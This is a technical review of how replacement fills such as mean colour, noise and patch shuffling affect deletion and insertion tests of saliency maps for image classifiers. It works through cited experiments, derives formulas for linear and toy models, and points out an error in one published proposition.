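Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut pictures into grids and shuffled the patches. They tested a ResNet-18 on shuffled versions of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, the network still classified 84.8% correctly with a 2×2 grid, 51.5% with 4×4 and 10.8% with 8×8. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 66.7%, 24.9% and 4.5%. They attributed the difference mainly to resolution, because Tiny ImageNet pictures are only 64 pixels wide and an 8×8 grid leaves patches 8 original pixels across.

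Burgert and colleagues ran a larger and more recent comparison. They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the originals and four altered versions: shuffled on a 3×3 grid, shuffled on a 6×6 grid, smoothed to suppress texture, and converted to greyscale. Each person saw only one version of a picture, for 200 milliseconds. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table gives accuracy on shuffled pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

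| | 3×3 grid | 6×6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| ResNet-50, basic training (convolutional) | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training (convolutional) | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% |
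| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on images and captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% |

A 3×3 grid on a 224×224 picture gives patches about 75 pixels wide, and shuffling them barely affects how well most of these networks recognise the object. With 37-pixel patches, the effect depends heavily on the network. The same patch shuffle could therefore produce a steep deletion curve for one ResNet-50 and a shallow one for another that differs only in its training.

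The 0.5 threshold makes the losses look somewhat larger than counting only the top category would. With only the top category counted, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36.1% on the 6×6 grid and ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8%. The choice of easy pictures doesn't seem to explain the results, because the average over all 1,000 ImageNet classes on the same grid was 24%, close to the 27.6% in the table.

Shuffling patches impairs recognition of some classes much less than others. Burgert and colleagues list corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall among those affected unusually little. Shuffled zebra patches still have stripes, so a deletion test that shuffles patches would hide very little of what identifies a zebra. Shuffling also did less damage in their tests of ResNet-50s trained on medical and satellite images than it did on ordinary photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour and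 the satellite networks more on texture, both of which patch shuffling keeps.

Combining patch shuffling with smoothing leaves little except colour. The ResNet-50s lost nearly all their accuracy on ordinary photographs altered this way. This suggests that the colour histogram, which pixel shuffling preserves, helps such a network little, although it could matter more for medical images.

### Damage from block edges

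Part of the harm might come from the grid of artificial edges rather than from the rearrangement itself. To test this, Burgert and colleagues shuffled each picture and pasted only the two-pixel-wide strips along its patch boundaries onto the unshuffled original. This adds the grid lines of a shuffled picture but leaves every patch in its proper place. Each cell gives relative accuracy with the pasted grid, then with the full shuffle.

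| Network | 2×2 grid | 4×4 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.0% / 92.1% | 80.9% / 54.8% | 54.0% / 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 98.3% / 98.0% | 87.0% / 83.7% | 55.4% / 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 99.1% / 98.3% | 95.7% / 85.9% | 91.1% / 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that edges alone can't explain the damage, because the full shuffle always does more. But edges account for much of the ResNets' loss. On the 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 loses 46 points from the pasted lines alone, about half of its total loss of 93. The lines account for about two thirds of the loss for the ResNet-50 with modern training, and only about a seventh for ConvNeXtV2. These shares are rough and probably somewhat too high, because the pasted strips also interrupt real contours.

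Modern training seems to have made the ResNet-50 more tolerant of rearrangement but not of edges. On the 8×8 grid, its accuracy under the full shuffle is five times as high as with basic training, while its accuracy with the pasted lines is almost the same.

Shuffling patches avoids the false outlines of a flat fill but introduces false edges where the patches meet, and smaller patches add more of them. Mean-colour replacement also creates edges, so this is no reason to prefer it. Unfamiliarity with shuffled pictures does not fully explain why shuffling lowers a network's accuracy. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* trained a convolutional network on shuffled pictures, and the network still lost considerable accuracy with four slices per side.

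### Texture or shape

These experiments grew out of a dispute about what convolutional networks rely on. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues published tests of people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while the networks mostly used texture, and many researchers concluded that such networks have a texture bias.

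Zhang and Zhu supported that view with patch shuffling, which they describe as preserving most texture and destroying most shape. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarially trained ones, which learned from pictures altered slightly to mislead them. On the 2×2 grid, the ordinary network kept 84.8% and one of the most strongly adversarially trained networks kept 58.1%. On the 4×4 grid, they kept 51.5% and 20.1%. An ordinary network with limited training, which was about as accurate on intact pictures as the adversarially trained one, kept 75.6% on the 2×2 grid and 33.4% on the 4×4 grid. Lower accuracy therefore explains only part of the gap, and the adversarially trained network seemed to depend more on shape.

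Burgert and colleagues reject a built-in texture bias. They argue that the textures in the 2019 pictures also contained pieces of contour and covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class an unfair advantage. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards shape. In Burgert and colleagues' own test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 27.6% after the 6×6 shuffle. They infer that the network relies mainly on local shape.

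The two shuffling experiments had similar results. On grids of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8, Zhang and Zhu's ordinary network kept 85%, 52% and 11%, and the basic ResNet-50 of Burgert and colleagues kept 92%, 55% and 7%. Zhang and Zhu stress that this is more than an adversarially trained network keeps, while Burgert and colleagues stress that it is less than people keep, or than the same network keeps when texture is removed. These statements can both be true. The remaining disagreement is largely about words, since a patch 40 pixels wide may contain fur as well as an eye, and the eye could count as texture or as local shape. The label makes little difference to an insertion or deletion test, because large patches carry much of the evidence for a class with them when they move, whatever that evidence is called.

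### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. To record where a patch came from, it adds a position embedding, a second list of numbers learned for each place in the grid. If $E$ turns the patch content $x_q$ into numbers and $e_q$ is the embedding for place $q$, the token is $Ex_q + e_q$. After a patch shuffle, the tokens are

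$$\{Ex_{\pi(q)} + e_q\} = \{Ex_q + e_{\pi^{-1}(q)}\}$$

*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) notes that a standard vision transformer gives the same output whether the image's patches are shuffled or the patches stay in place and their position embeddings are shuffled. The embeddings are its only record of token order. If the shuffled patches coincide with the tokens, each token keeps its original content and contains no artificial edges. All the damage then comes from wrong positions, so a transformer that did not use position would give the same output as it did before shuffling.

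In the comparison by Burgert and colleagues, the transformers did better on the 6×6 grid than most of the convolutional networks, but training may explain much of the difference. The plain ViT scored about the same as the ResNet-50 with modern training. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) gives more direct evidence that training matters. A ConvNeXt trained on pictures with patches from other pictures mixed in was tested on 4, 16, 64 and 196 shuffled patches. This network's lead over an ordinary ConvNeXt grew with the number of patches to more than 20%, and it stayed level with the transformer Swin throughout.

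*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* tests both kinds of shuffling on the same transformers, using STL-10, a set of 96×96-pixel images in ten classes. A ViT trained with labels reached 98.9% accuracy on the intact images.

| Patch width | Whole patches moved | Pixels shuffled inside patches |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pixels | 89.0% | 46.0% |
| 4 pixels | 43.7% | 70.9% |

Patch size has opposite effects on the two kinds of shuffling. Moving whole patches preserves recognisable parts when the patches are large, but little when they are small. Shuffling the pixels inside each patch destroys a lot of structure when the patches are large, but leaves a fairly detailed mosaic when they are small. DINO, a transformer trained without labels, showed the same pattern at slightly higher accuracy. The figures come from comparing the network's internal features for each picture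 with those for other pictures, using one fixed permutation for the whole dataset, so they don't predict the height of a deletion curve.

None of these transformer experiments shows how much of the loss comes from position alone. Enlarging the STL-10 pictures to 224 pixels made the 24-pixel patches 56 pixels wide, or three and a half 16-pixel tokens. The 37-pixel patches of Burgert and colleagues don't line up with 16-pixel tokens either, so artificial edges ran through many tokens. Their test with pasted grid lines didn't include a transformer.

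## How the two replacements change scores in simple models

A deep network's response to grey squares or shuffled patches is hard to predict, but the whole deletion curve of a small model can be worked out by hand. For a linear model, an exact formula gives the effect of the replacement on the insertion and deletion curves and shows when mean colour and shuffling must give the same score.

### Removing pixels from a linear model

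A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Replacing pixel $i$ by a constant $c$ changes only one term of the sum, so the score drops by

$$d_i = w_i x_i - w_i c = w_i(x_i - c)$$

The drop is zero for a pixel that matches the fill. If the weight is positive and the pixel is darker than the fill, the drop is negative, so removing the pixel raises the score.

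The drops add up as the test goes on. The pixel removed at step $j$ lowers that point of the curve and every later one, so the deletion score is

$$A = f(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(n-j+\tfrac12\right)d_{(j)}$$

where $d_{(j)}$ is the drop of the pixel removed at step $j$. Early removals have the largest multipliers, so the best map removes pixels in descending order of $d_i$.

For two pixels with weights $w = (2, 1)$, values $x = (0.6, 0.9)$ and $b = 0$, the intact image has a score of 2.1 and a mean of 0.75.

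| Fill | Drop from pixel 1 | Drop from pixel 2 | Deletion score, pixel 1 first | Deletion score, pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.975 | 1.125 |
| 0.75 (image mean) | −0.3 | 0.15 | 2.288 | 2.063 |

With a black fill, the better map removes pixel 1 first. With the image mean, the better map removes pixel 2 first. The order switches at $c = 0.3$, where both drops equal 0.6. Two pixels $i$ and $j$ switch at

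$$c^* = \frac{w_i x_i - w_j x_j}{w_i - w_j}$$

so pixels with equal weights never switch, whatever flat colour the tester picks.

This gives some explanation methods a built-in advantage. For a linear model, Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel by the model's gradient there, returns $w_i x_i$, which gives the perfect order for a black fill. Integrated Gradients with a reference picture of colour $c$ returns $w_i(x_i-c)$, which gives the perfect order for that colour. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of revealing it, taken over all orders in which the features could be revealed. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP returns $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, a formula that *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019)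 also uses to check its estimates. This gives the perfect order for a fill that replaces each pixel with its average over the dataset, and also for the single dataset-mean colour if that average is the same at every position.

In a linear model, the best order is also best wherever the tester stops, because the $k$ largest drops always add up to more than any other $k$ drops. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives the general condition for insertion, which is that the best set of $k$ features must always be part of the best set of $k+1$. This can fail in other models. If patch A alone gives a score of 0.6, while B and C give 0.9 together but little separately, the best single patch is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best at both sizes.

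### A shuffled copy gives the same average score as the image mean

Suppose the tester shuffles all $P$ pixels of the image once and fills every gap from that copy. Each original pixel is equally likely to land in any given position, so the fill at position $i$ has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\pi(i)}] = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} x_j = \mu_{\text{image}}$$

A linear model's average output equals its output on the average input. For any set $S$ of removed pixels, the expected score is therefore

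$$f(x) - \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(x_i - \mu_{\text{image}})$$

which is exactly the score with the image-mean fill. The two deletion curves agree on average at every step and for every map.

The two-pixel example has only two possible shuffles, one that leaves the pixels alone and one that swaps them. Removing pixel 1 gives 2.1 or 2.7, which average 2.4. Removing pixel 2 gives 2.1 or 1.8, which average 1.95. Removing both gives 2.1 or 2.4, which average 2.25. Mean-colour replacement gives scores equal to these three averages.

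The equality holds for averages only. The variance of the score on a fully shuffled image is

$$\frac{1}{P-1}\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2\sum_i (x_i-\mu_{\text{image}})^2$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean weight. In the example this gives a standard deviation of 0.15, and averaging over 100 independent shuffles cuts it to 0.015. With a single shuffle, a linear model could still seem to prefer a different map under the two fills, by chance alone.

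Other kinds of shuffling also correspond to flat or nearly flat fills. Shuffling pixels within a patch corresponds to filling the patch with its mean colour, and if the model gives every pixel in the patch the same weight, neither replacement changes the score. Moving whole patches corresponds to repeating an "average patch", in which each pixel is the average of the pixels at that position in all the patches. In most photographs, the average patch would be close to a flat patch of the image's mean colour.

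If the tester rejects shuffles that leave any pixel in place, the expected fill for each pixel becomes the average of all the other pixels. Every drop then grows by a factor of $P/(P-1)$, and the best order stays the same. With $n$ patches the factor is $n/(n-1)$, which makes drops a third larger with four patches and about 0.5% larger with 196.

In a linear model, the score from filling with the dataset mean differs from the average shuffled score by $(\mu_{\text{image}}-\mu_{\text{data}})\sum_{i\in S}w_i$, so the two fills can give different scores for a very dark or very bright image.

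### Shuffling only the removed pixels breaks the equality

If removed pixels trade places only with each other, the expected fill is the mean $\mu_S$ of the removed pixels. The expected drop becomes

$$\sum_{i\in S} w_i(x_i-\mu_S)$$

This is the number of removed pixels times the covariance between their weights and their values. It equals the image-mean drop once the test has removed every pixel, because $\mu_S$ is then the image mean, but usually not before.

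In the two-pixel example, when pixels are shuffled, removing either pixel alone leaves the score at 2.1, and removing both raises it to 2.25 on average. Both maps therefore get a deletion score of 2.138, whereas replacing pixels with the image mean gives scores that differ by 0.225. Similarly, if a model adds up brightness over an object with equal weights, shuffling pixels inside the object doesn't change their sum, so the curve stays flat until the removals reach pixels with other weights.

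The effect of removing a pixel now also depends on which others are missing. Removing pixels $i$ and $j$ together lowers the score by $(w_i-w_j)(x_i-x_j)/2$ on average, though removing either one alone does not lower it. This way of shuffling therefore creates interactions between pixels in a model that has none, so sorting pixels by a fixed score drop for each one no longer finds the best order.

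### Picard and colleagues' linear propositions

Picard and colleagues use a linear model to argue that the best explanation method depends on the fill. Their first proposition is that, with a fill of zero, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion (which removes one region at a time and records the drop) all minimise the deletion score. This agrees with $d_i = w_i x_i$, provided that Integrated Gradients and Occlusion also use zero as their reference. The proof is missing a minus sign partway through, and the formula for Integrated Gradients has an incorrect extra factor of one half, but neither changes the conclusion.

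In their second proposition, Picard and colleagues have the tester add a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel instead of replacing it. They conclude that the best methods are then Saliency, which ranks pixels by the gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Both return $w_i$ for a linear model, so the tester removes the pixels with the largest weights first.

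The sign appears to be wrong. The noise averages ½, so each removal changes the score by $+\tfrac12 w_i$ on average, and the expected drop is

$$d_i = -\tfrac12 w_i$$

The smallest weight gives the largest drop, so the tester should remove the smallest weights first to keep the curve low. This is the reverse of the stated order. In the two-pixel example, removing pixel 1 first gives the curve 2.1, 3.1, 3.6 and a deletion score of 2.975, while removing pixel 2 first gives 2.1, 2.6, 3.6 and a score of 2.725. Saliency and SmoothGrad therefore have the worst possible order here. The proof uses the rearrangement inequality, which says that a sum of products is smallest when one list rises as the other falls. The coefficients fall with each step, so the weights should rise.

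A corollary extends both propositions to insertion, where the noise part needs the same correction. The stated order would be right if the noise had a negative mean. With zero-mean noise, every order would have the same expected score. If the noise replaced the pixel, as the uniform fill does in Picard and colleagues' experiments, the expected drop would be $w_i(x_i-\tfrac12)$, the same as for a mid-grey fill.

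The broader claim that the best method for a linear model depends on the fill still holds, as black and the image mean show with two pixels. But the propositions don't distinguish mean colour from shuffling, because in a linear model the same order is best for both the image mean and a shuffled copy. If methods consistently rank differently under those two fills on a real network, and the tester has averaged over enough shuffles, the network's non-linearity must be the cause.

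### The gap in non-linear models

Let $X'$ be the image with its gaps filled at random, and let $\mathbb{E}X'$ be the average of all such images. For any model, the average shuffled score minus the score on the average image is

$$J = \mathbb{E}f(X') - f(\mathbb{E}X')$$

When the replaced pixels are filled from a shuffled copy of the image, $\mathbb{E}X'$ is the image with those pixels set to its mean colour, so $J$ is exactly the difference in score between the two replacements.

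*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) similarly distinguishes methods that set missing features to a default value from methods that average the model's output over random draws. Lundberg and Lee treat the default value as a shortcut for the average, and this shortcut is exact if the model is linear. They draw from a dataset rather than from the picture itself, but the algebra is the same.

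*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) gives an example in which filling in the mean makes a model's prediction too low. The model squares its input, and the missing variable averages ½ while its square averages ⅓. The prediction should therefore be ⅓, but filling in the mean gives ¼, because squaring magnifies large values more than small ones.

*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) analyses logistic regression, a two-class model that turns a linear score, the logit, into a probability through an S-shaped function. Because of that curve, the mean fill gives a higher probability than the average over random fills if the model favours the class under every possible fill, and a lower one if it always favours the other class. Suppose the logit is 3 with the mean fill and either 1 or 5 with shuffling. The mean fill gives a probability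 of 95%, while the shuffled pictures give 73% and 99%, an average of 86%. At a logit of −3 with the same spread, the mean fill gives 5% and shuffling averages 14%. A shuffled deletion curve should therefore start falling sooner than a mean-colour curve and end higher, even if the logits are the same on average.

This can also change which map scores better. Suppose that removing patch A leaves a logit of 1.5 or 2.5, depending on the shuffle, and removing patch B leaves 0.1 or 4.1. The mean fill gives the average logits, 2 for A and 2.1 for B, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 89%, so a deletion test scores the map that removes A first as better. Shuffling gives average probabilities of 87% for A and 75% for B, so the map that removes B first scores better. In linear models, the two fills therefore give the same average score when the tester uses logits, but can give different ones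 when the tester uses probabilities.

### A formula for smooth models, and why ReLU networks need the exact gap

If a model is smooth, a second-order Taylor expansion around the mean-filled image gives an approximate gap. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

$$J \approx \frac12\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X'_i, X'_j)$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the model's output with respect to pixels $i$ and $j$, which measures the output's curvature. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) uses the same product of covariance and curvature in its formula for approximate Shapley values, where the product divides the gap among the features.

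For pixels filled from one shuffled copy, each filled value has variance $V$, the total pixel variance of the image, and any two have covariance $-V/(P-1)$. The formula becomes

$$J \approx \frac{V}{2}\left(\sum_{i\in S}H_{ii} - \frac{1}{P-1}\sum_{i\ne j\in S}H_{ij}\right)$$

The gap should be small in low-contrast pictures and early in the test. Each covariance is tiny in a large image, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of removed pixels, so the second sum can matter by the end of the test. The formula is exact for a model that multiplies the two example pixels. The mean fill gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and shuffling always gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the gap is −0.0225.

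Many image networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero inside each piece and undefined at the kinks. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that their second-order formula therefore excludes such networks. Within one piece, the formula would predict no gap, but shuffling can easily move the image into another piece.

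The edge detector $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - 0.1)$ responds when the left pixel is clearly brighter than the right one. It outputs zero on a flat image and on any image close to flat, so the formula predicts $J = 0$. Shuffling the values 0.6 and 0.9 gives an output of 0 in one arrangement and 0.2 in the other. The true gap is their average, 0.1, and it comes from a false edge that exists only in the shuffled picture. The gap for a single ReLU unit with a linear input is never negative, but later layers may subtract the unit's output, so the gap in the class score can have either sign.

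Goldwasser and Hooker suggest replacing the derivatives with differences over large steps, as they did for random forests. In a deletion test, it is easier to compute the gap directly by running the classifier on many shuffled pictures, averaging the outputs, and subtracting the output on the mean-filled picture. This check is also worth doing for smooth networks on images, because shuffling can change a pixel from black to white, and a local approximation may fail for such a large change.

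*What made you do this?* (2018) made nearly the same comparison in a text model. It masked one random word at a time, either with the average of all words' numerical representations or with a value drawn at random from the data, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average change in the prediction was −0.00070 with the mean (standard deviation 0.013) and −0.00074 with random draws (standard deviation 0.018). The averages differed very little, but each change came from replacing a single word, whereas a deletion test eventually replaces the whole picture.

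### Interactions between removed regions

Non-linear models can also make the effect of one removal depend on earlier ones. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out the consequences for the scores. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in output when the tester replaces feature $i$ alone, and let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the extra change from replacing both $i$ and $j$, beyond $\Delta_i + \Delta_j$. Larger sets have terms of the same kind. The sum of the points on the curve is

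$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} f(x^{(k)}) = \sum_{u}\left(n - \text{last}(u) + 1\right)\Delta_u$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements, $u$ runs over all sets of features, $\text{last}(u)$ is the step that replaces the last member of $u$, and the empty set contributes the intact score at every step. An interaction has no effect until its last member goes.

Suppose a goldfish picture has two eyes and two patches of water, and the model gives 4 points if at least one eye is present. The points drop to 0 only when both eyes are removed. A map that ranks the eyes first and second has the curve 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and a deletion score of 1.5. A map that ranks one eye first and the other last has the curve 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 and a score of 3.5.

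Because features can interact, even ordering them by exact Shapley values doesn't guarantee the best score. Hama and colleagues construct a case with three features that raise the output by 3, 2 and 1, plus an interaction between the first two. If that interaction is −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Starting from an output of zero, inserting the features in that order gives outputs that sum to 11. Swapping the last two features raises the sum to 11.5 because it delays the negative interaction. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) repeats this caution and uses the areas only as a guide in data where it can't compute true Shapley values.

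Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley order is best for an increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. With any fixed fill, the same order is therefore best for a two-class model's probability and its logit. The proof doesn't extend to probabilities averaged over random fills, as patches A and B in the logistic example showed. It also doesn't cover classifiers with many classes, where the target probability depends on several logits.

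Hama and colleagues also propose measuring each curve against a straight line between its two ends. In an additive model, the random-order control follows this line on average, but interactions can bend its curve away from the line. The line also accounts for different fills ending at different heights. For a photograph of an albatross, they report that one saliency map had deletion scores of 0.270 with black, 0.366 with white, 0.663 with a mean fill and 0.981 with blur. Its insertion scores, in the same order, were 0.201, 0.175, 0.187 and 0.740. This example shows how much the fill can change one map's scores, but not whether it changes the ranking of maps.

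### Three toy models

The following models depend on different properties of an image. Their input is the earlier greyscale image, with each of its four patches enlarged to 16×16 pixels. Patches A and B, with means of 200 and 120, form the top row, and C and D, with means of 80 and 40, form the bottom row. The image mean is 110 and the dataset mean is 115.

- The colour model takes the average brightness at each position and adds them up with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The intact score is 136.
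- The parts model gives 4 points for the pattern in patch A, 2 for the one in B, 1 for the one in C and none for D, wherever they appear. Flat colour and pixel noise get nothing. The intact score is 7.
- The layout model compares neighbouring patches. It gives one point each if A's position is at least 20 levels brighter than B's, A's than C's, B's than D's, and C's than D's. The intact score is 4.

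The table gives the predicted deletion curves when the map removes A, B, C and D in that order. Values for shuffling are averages over all possible shuffles.

| Replacement | Colour model | Parts model | Layout model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 136, 102, 100.5, 107.5, 115 | 7, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| Image mean | 136, 100, 97, 103, 110 | 7, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| Patch mean | 136 throughout | 7, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4 throughout |
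| Pixels within a patch | 136 throughout | 7, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4 throughout |
| Pixels across the image, from a shuffled copy | 136, 100, 97, 103, 110 | 7, 3, 1, 0, 0 | about 4, 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| Whole patches, from a shuffled copy | 136, 100, 97, 103, 110 | 7, 4.75, 4.5, 5.25, 7 | 4, 2.75, 2.75, 2.5, 2 |
| Whole patches, removed ones only | 136, 136, 132, 124, 110 | 7 throughout | 4, 4, 3.5, 3, 2 |

The colour model is linear, so the image mean and both shuffled copies give the same curve. The curve rises towards the end because C and D are darker than the fill. The patch mean and shuffling within patches never change the model's score, so a tester who used either would wrongly conclude that no patch matters.

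In the parts model, filling from a copy with shuffled patches makes the curve dip and then return to 7, because the fully shuffled picture contains every part again. Each gap receives 1.75 points of evidence on average, a quarter of the total. The deletion score rises from 1.875 with the image mean to 5.375, but every removal order gets the same increase of 3.5, so the differences between maps don't change. Measuring the curve against the straight line between its endpoints removes this shift, since the curve lies 1.625 below that line on average with either fill. If only the removed patches trade places, the score stays at 7 for every map, so the test cannot distinguish between maps.

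The layout model keeps half its points on average when the picture is fully shuffled, because a random arrangement satisfies each comparison half the time. A stricter version that scored only when all four comparisons held would succeed in one arrangement out of twelve. With the image mean, removing A first lowers the score to 3 and removing D first lowers it to 2, because a mid-grey patch in D's place makes both comparisons with its neighbours fail. With whole patches from a shuffled copy, both removals give an average of 2.75. Two maps that differ only in whether A or D comes first would therefore tie under shuffling, but with the image mean the one that starts with D would rank higher.

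Real networks combine these behaviours. A pure parts model would score just as well after its patches were moved intact, but the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested scored worse. Those networks also reacted to false edges, which none of the three toy models can detect.

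## Information removal and unfamiliar images

A toy model gives a meaningful output for any picture, but a trained network has only learned to classify pictures like those in its training set. Its output may be unpredictable for a goldfish covered in grey squares or a fish tank turned into coloured noise. Researchers call such pictures out-of-distribution images. If the goldfish probability falls during a deletion test, the deletion may have removed evidence that the network used, or the network may be responding to how unfamiliar the filled picture is.

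According to Picard and colleagues, a replacement that keeps these two causes apart should remove the information in the region it covers and keep the picture familiar to the network. It should not depend on the picture, because a fill made from the picture may carry over some of its content. It should also suit the network under test, because which inputs work as empty differs between networks. The dataset mean doesn't depend on the picture, but the image mean, the patch mean and every kind of shuffling do. None of these replacements is adapted to the network.

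### Measuring removal and unfamiliarity

Picard and colleagues tested a ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer, using more than 20,000 saliency maps produced with the default settings in Xplique. Their eleven replacements were:

- flat colours: zero, the dataset mean, the dataset median, the image mean and a randomly chosen colour
- noise: random values from a uniform or a normal distribution
- shuffles: pixels moved across the whole image or within a limited area
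- frequency changes: a random rearrangement of either the strengths (magnitudes) or the positions (phases) of the waves that make up the picture

The list includes neither the patch mean nor the shuffling of whole patches, so the results don't cover those two.

To measure how much information was removed, they tracked the energy of the logits as the fill replaced more of the image. They reasoned that a network produces large logits when it detects evidence for a class, so low energy means little information is left. They also describe the plotted quantity as the mean logit and give no formula.

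Both versions have a weakness, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If three classes have logits of 2, 2 and 2, the sum of squares is 12, the mean is 2, and each class gets a probability of 33%. With logits of 0, 0 and 2, the sum of squares falls to 4 and the mean to 0.67, but the last class now gets 79%. By either measure, the second picture would seem emptier, although the network is far more confident about what it shows. Reporting the spread of the softmax probabilities as well would be safer.

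To measure unfamiliarity, they used the network's penultimate layer, which turns each picture $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, its features. The score is the distance to the nearest training picture:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert g(x) - g(x^{(i)})\rVert$$

The distance uses the network's own features, so it measures how unusual an image is for that network rather than for a person. A small distance doesn't make a fill neutral, because pasting a truck over the goldfish would produce a very familiar picture with strong evidence for the wrong class. Only the nearest neighbour counts, so one odd training picture could give a strange fill a small distance.

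### The trade-off between removal and familiarity

Among the eleven replacements, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. Picard and colleagues conclude that none of them both removes information well and keeps the image close to the training data.

Part of this conflict follows from the measures themselves. Let $m$ be the length of the shortest feature list among the training pictures. By the triangle inequality,

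$$d(x) \ge m - \lVert g(x)\rVert$$

If a fill removes everything the last layer could use, $g(x)$ is zero and the distance is exactly $m$. Every ImageNet picture shows something, so $m$ is unlikely to be close to zero, and a picture with no evidence for any class will be at least somewhat unfamiliar. It therefore makes more sense to measure how much unfamiliarity a fill adds beyond this minimum than to demand none.

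Picard and colleagues plot the position of each fill but don't list the values. They do say that the benchmark in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024), whose five fills include the dataset mean, lacks fills with high information removal. This suggests that the dataset mean lies towards the end of the trade-off where pictures stay more familiar but keep more evidence.

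The text makes no similar remark about the image mean or the shuffles. Shuffling within a small area should remove little information, because the coarse layout survives. Shuffling pixels across the whole image should remove much more and produce very unfamiliar noise. The image mean should be close to the dataset mean, except in unusually dark, bright or colourful pictures. These predictions are based on what each method preserves, and a tester could check them with the two measures above.

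Picard and colleagues' neutrality check on fully replaced images is also inconclusive. Their main text reports confident predictions for most of the eight fills, but their appendix reports them for only some.

### Unfamiliar images and the insertion score

Picard and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar the images were at each step of the two tests. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly measures how a network handles out-of-distribution images, and that it gives higher scores to maps that make the images familiar to the network again in the fewest steps.

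The shape of the curves partly explains this contrast. In the four-patch goldfish example, the deletion trapezoids had heights of 0.7, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, and the insertion trapezoids had heights of 0.35, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9. If pictures are unfamiliar to the network once the fill covers more than a quarter of them, unfamiliar pictures contribute 46% of the deletion score and 68% of the insertion score, although they make up three quarters of each test. A good map makes the deletion curve fall early, so most of its area comes from the first few steps. The insertion curve stays high for most of the test, so its area is spread over many more steps.

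The 80% figure also describes the score rather than the comparison between explanation methods. The deletion curves of the two goldfish maps differed at only one point, after the first removal. If the network handles those two pictures normally, the comparison is sound, however strange the later pictures are. A tester should therefore check how unfamiliar the pictures are at the steps where two methods' curves differ. The figure also depends on the cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which Picard and colleagues don't state.

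Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about insertion, because good maps differ from bad ones in their early gains, and those gains all come from pictures that are mostly fill.

### Missingness bias

Earlier work found that the fill can affect predictions more than the loss of content does. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed 16×16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet pictures by painting the patches black for a ResNet-50 and leaving out the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer.

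When half the patches were blacked out at random, the ResNet-50 often predicted one of a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle or carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original one. Jain and colleagues measured how closely the predictions were related using WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which a goldfish is closer to an eel than to a carton. The transformer's predictions usually stayed the same or changed to a related class.

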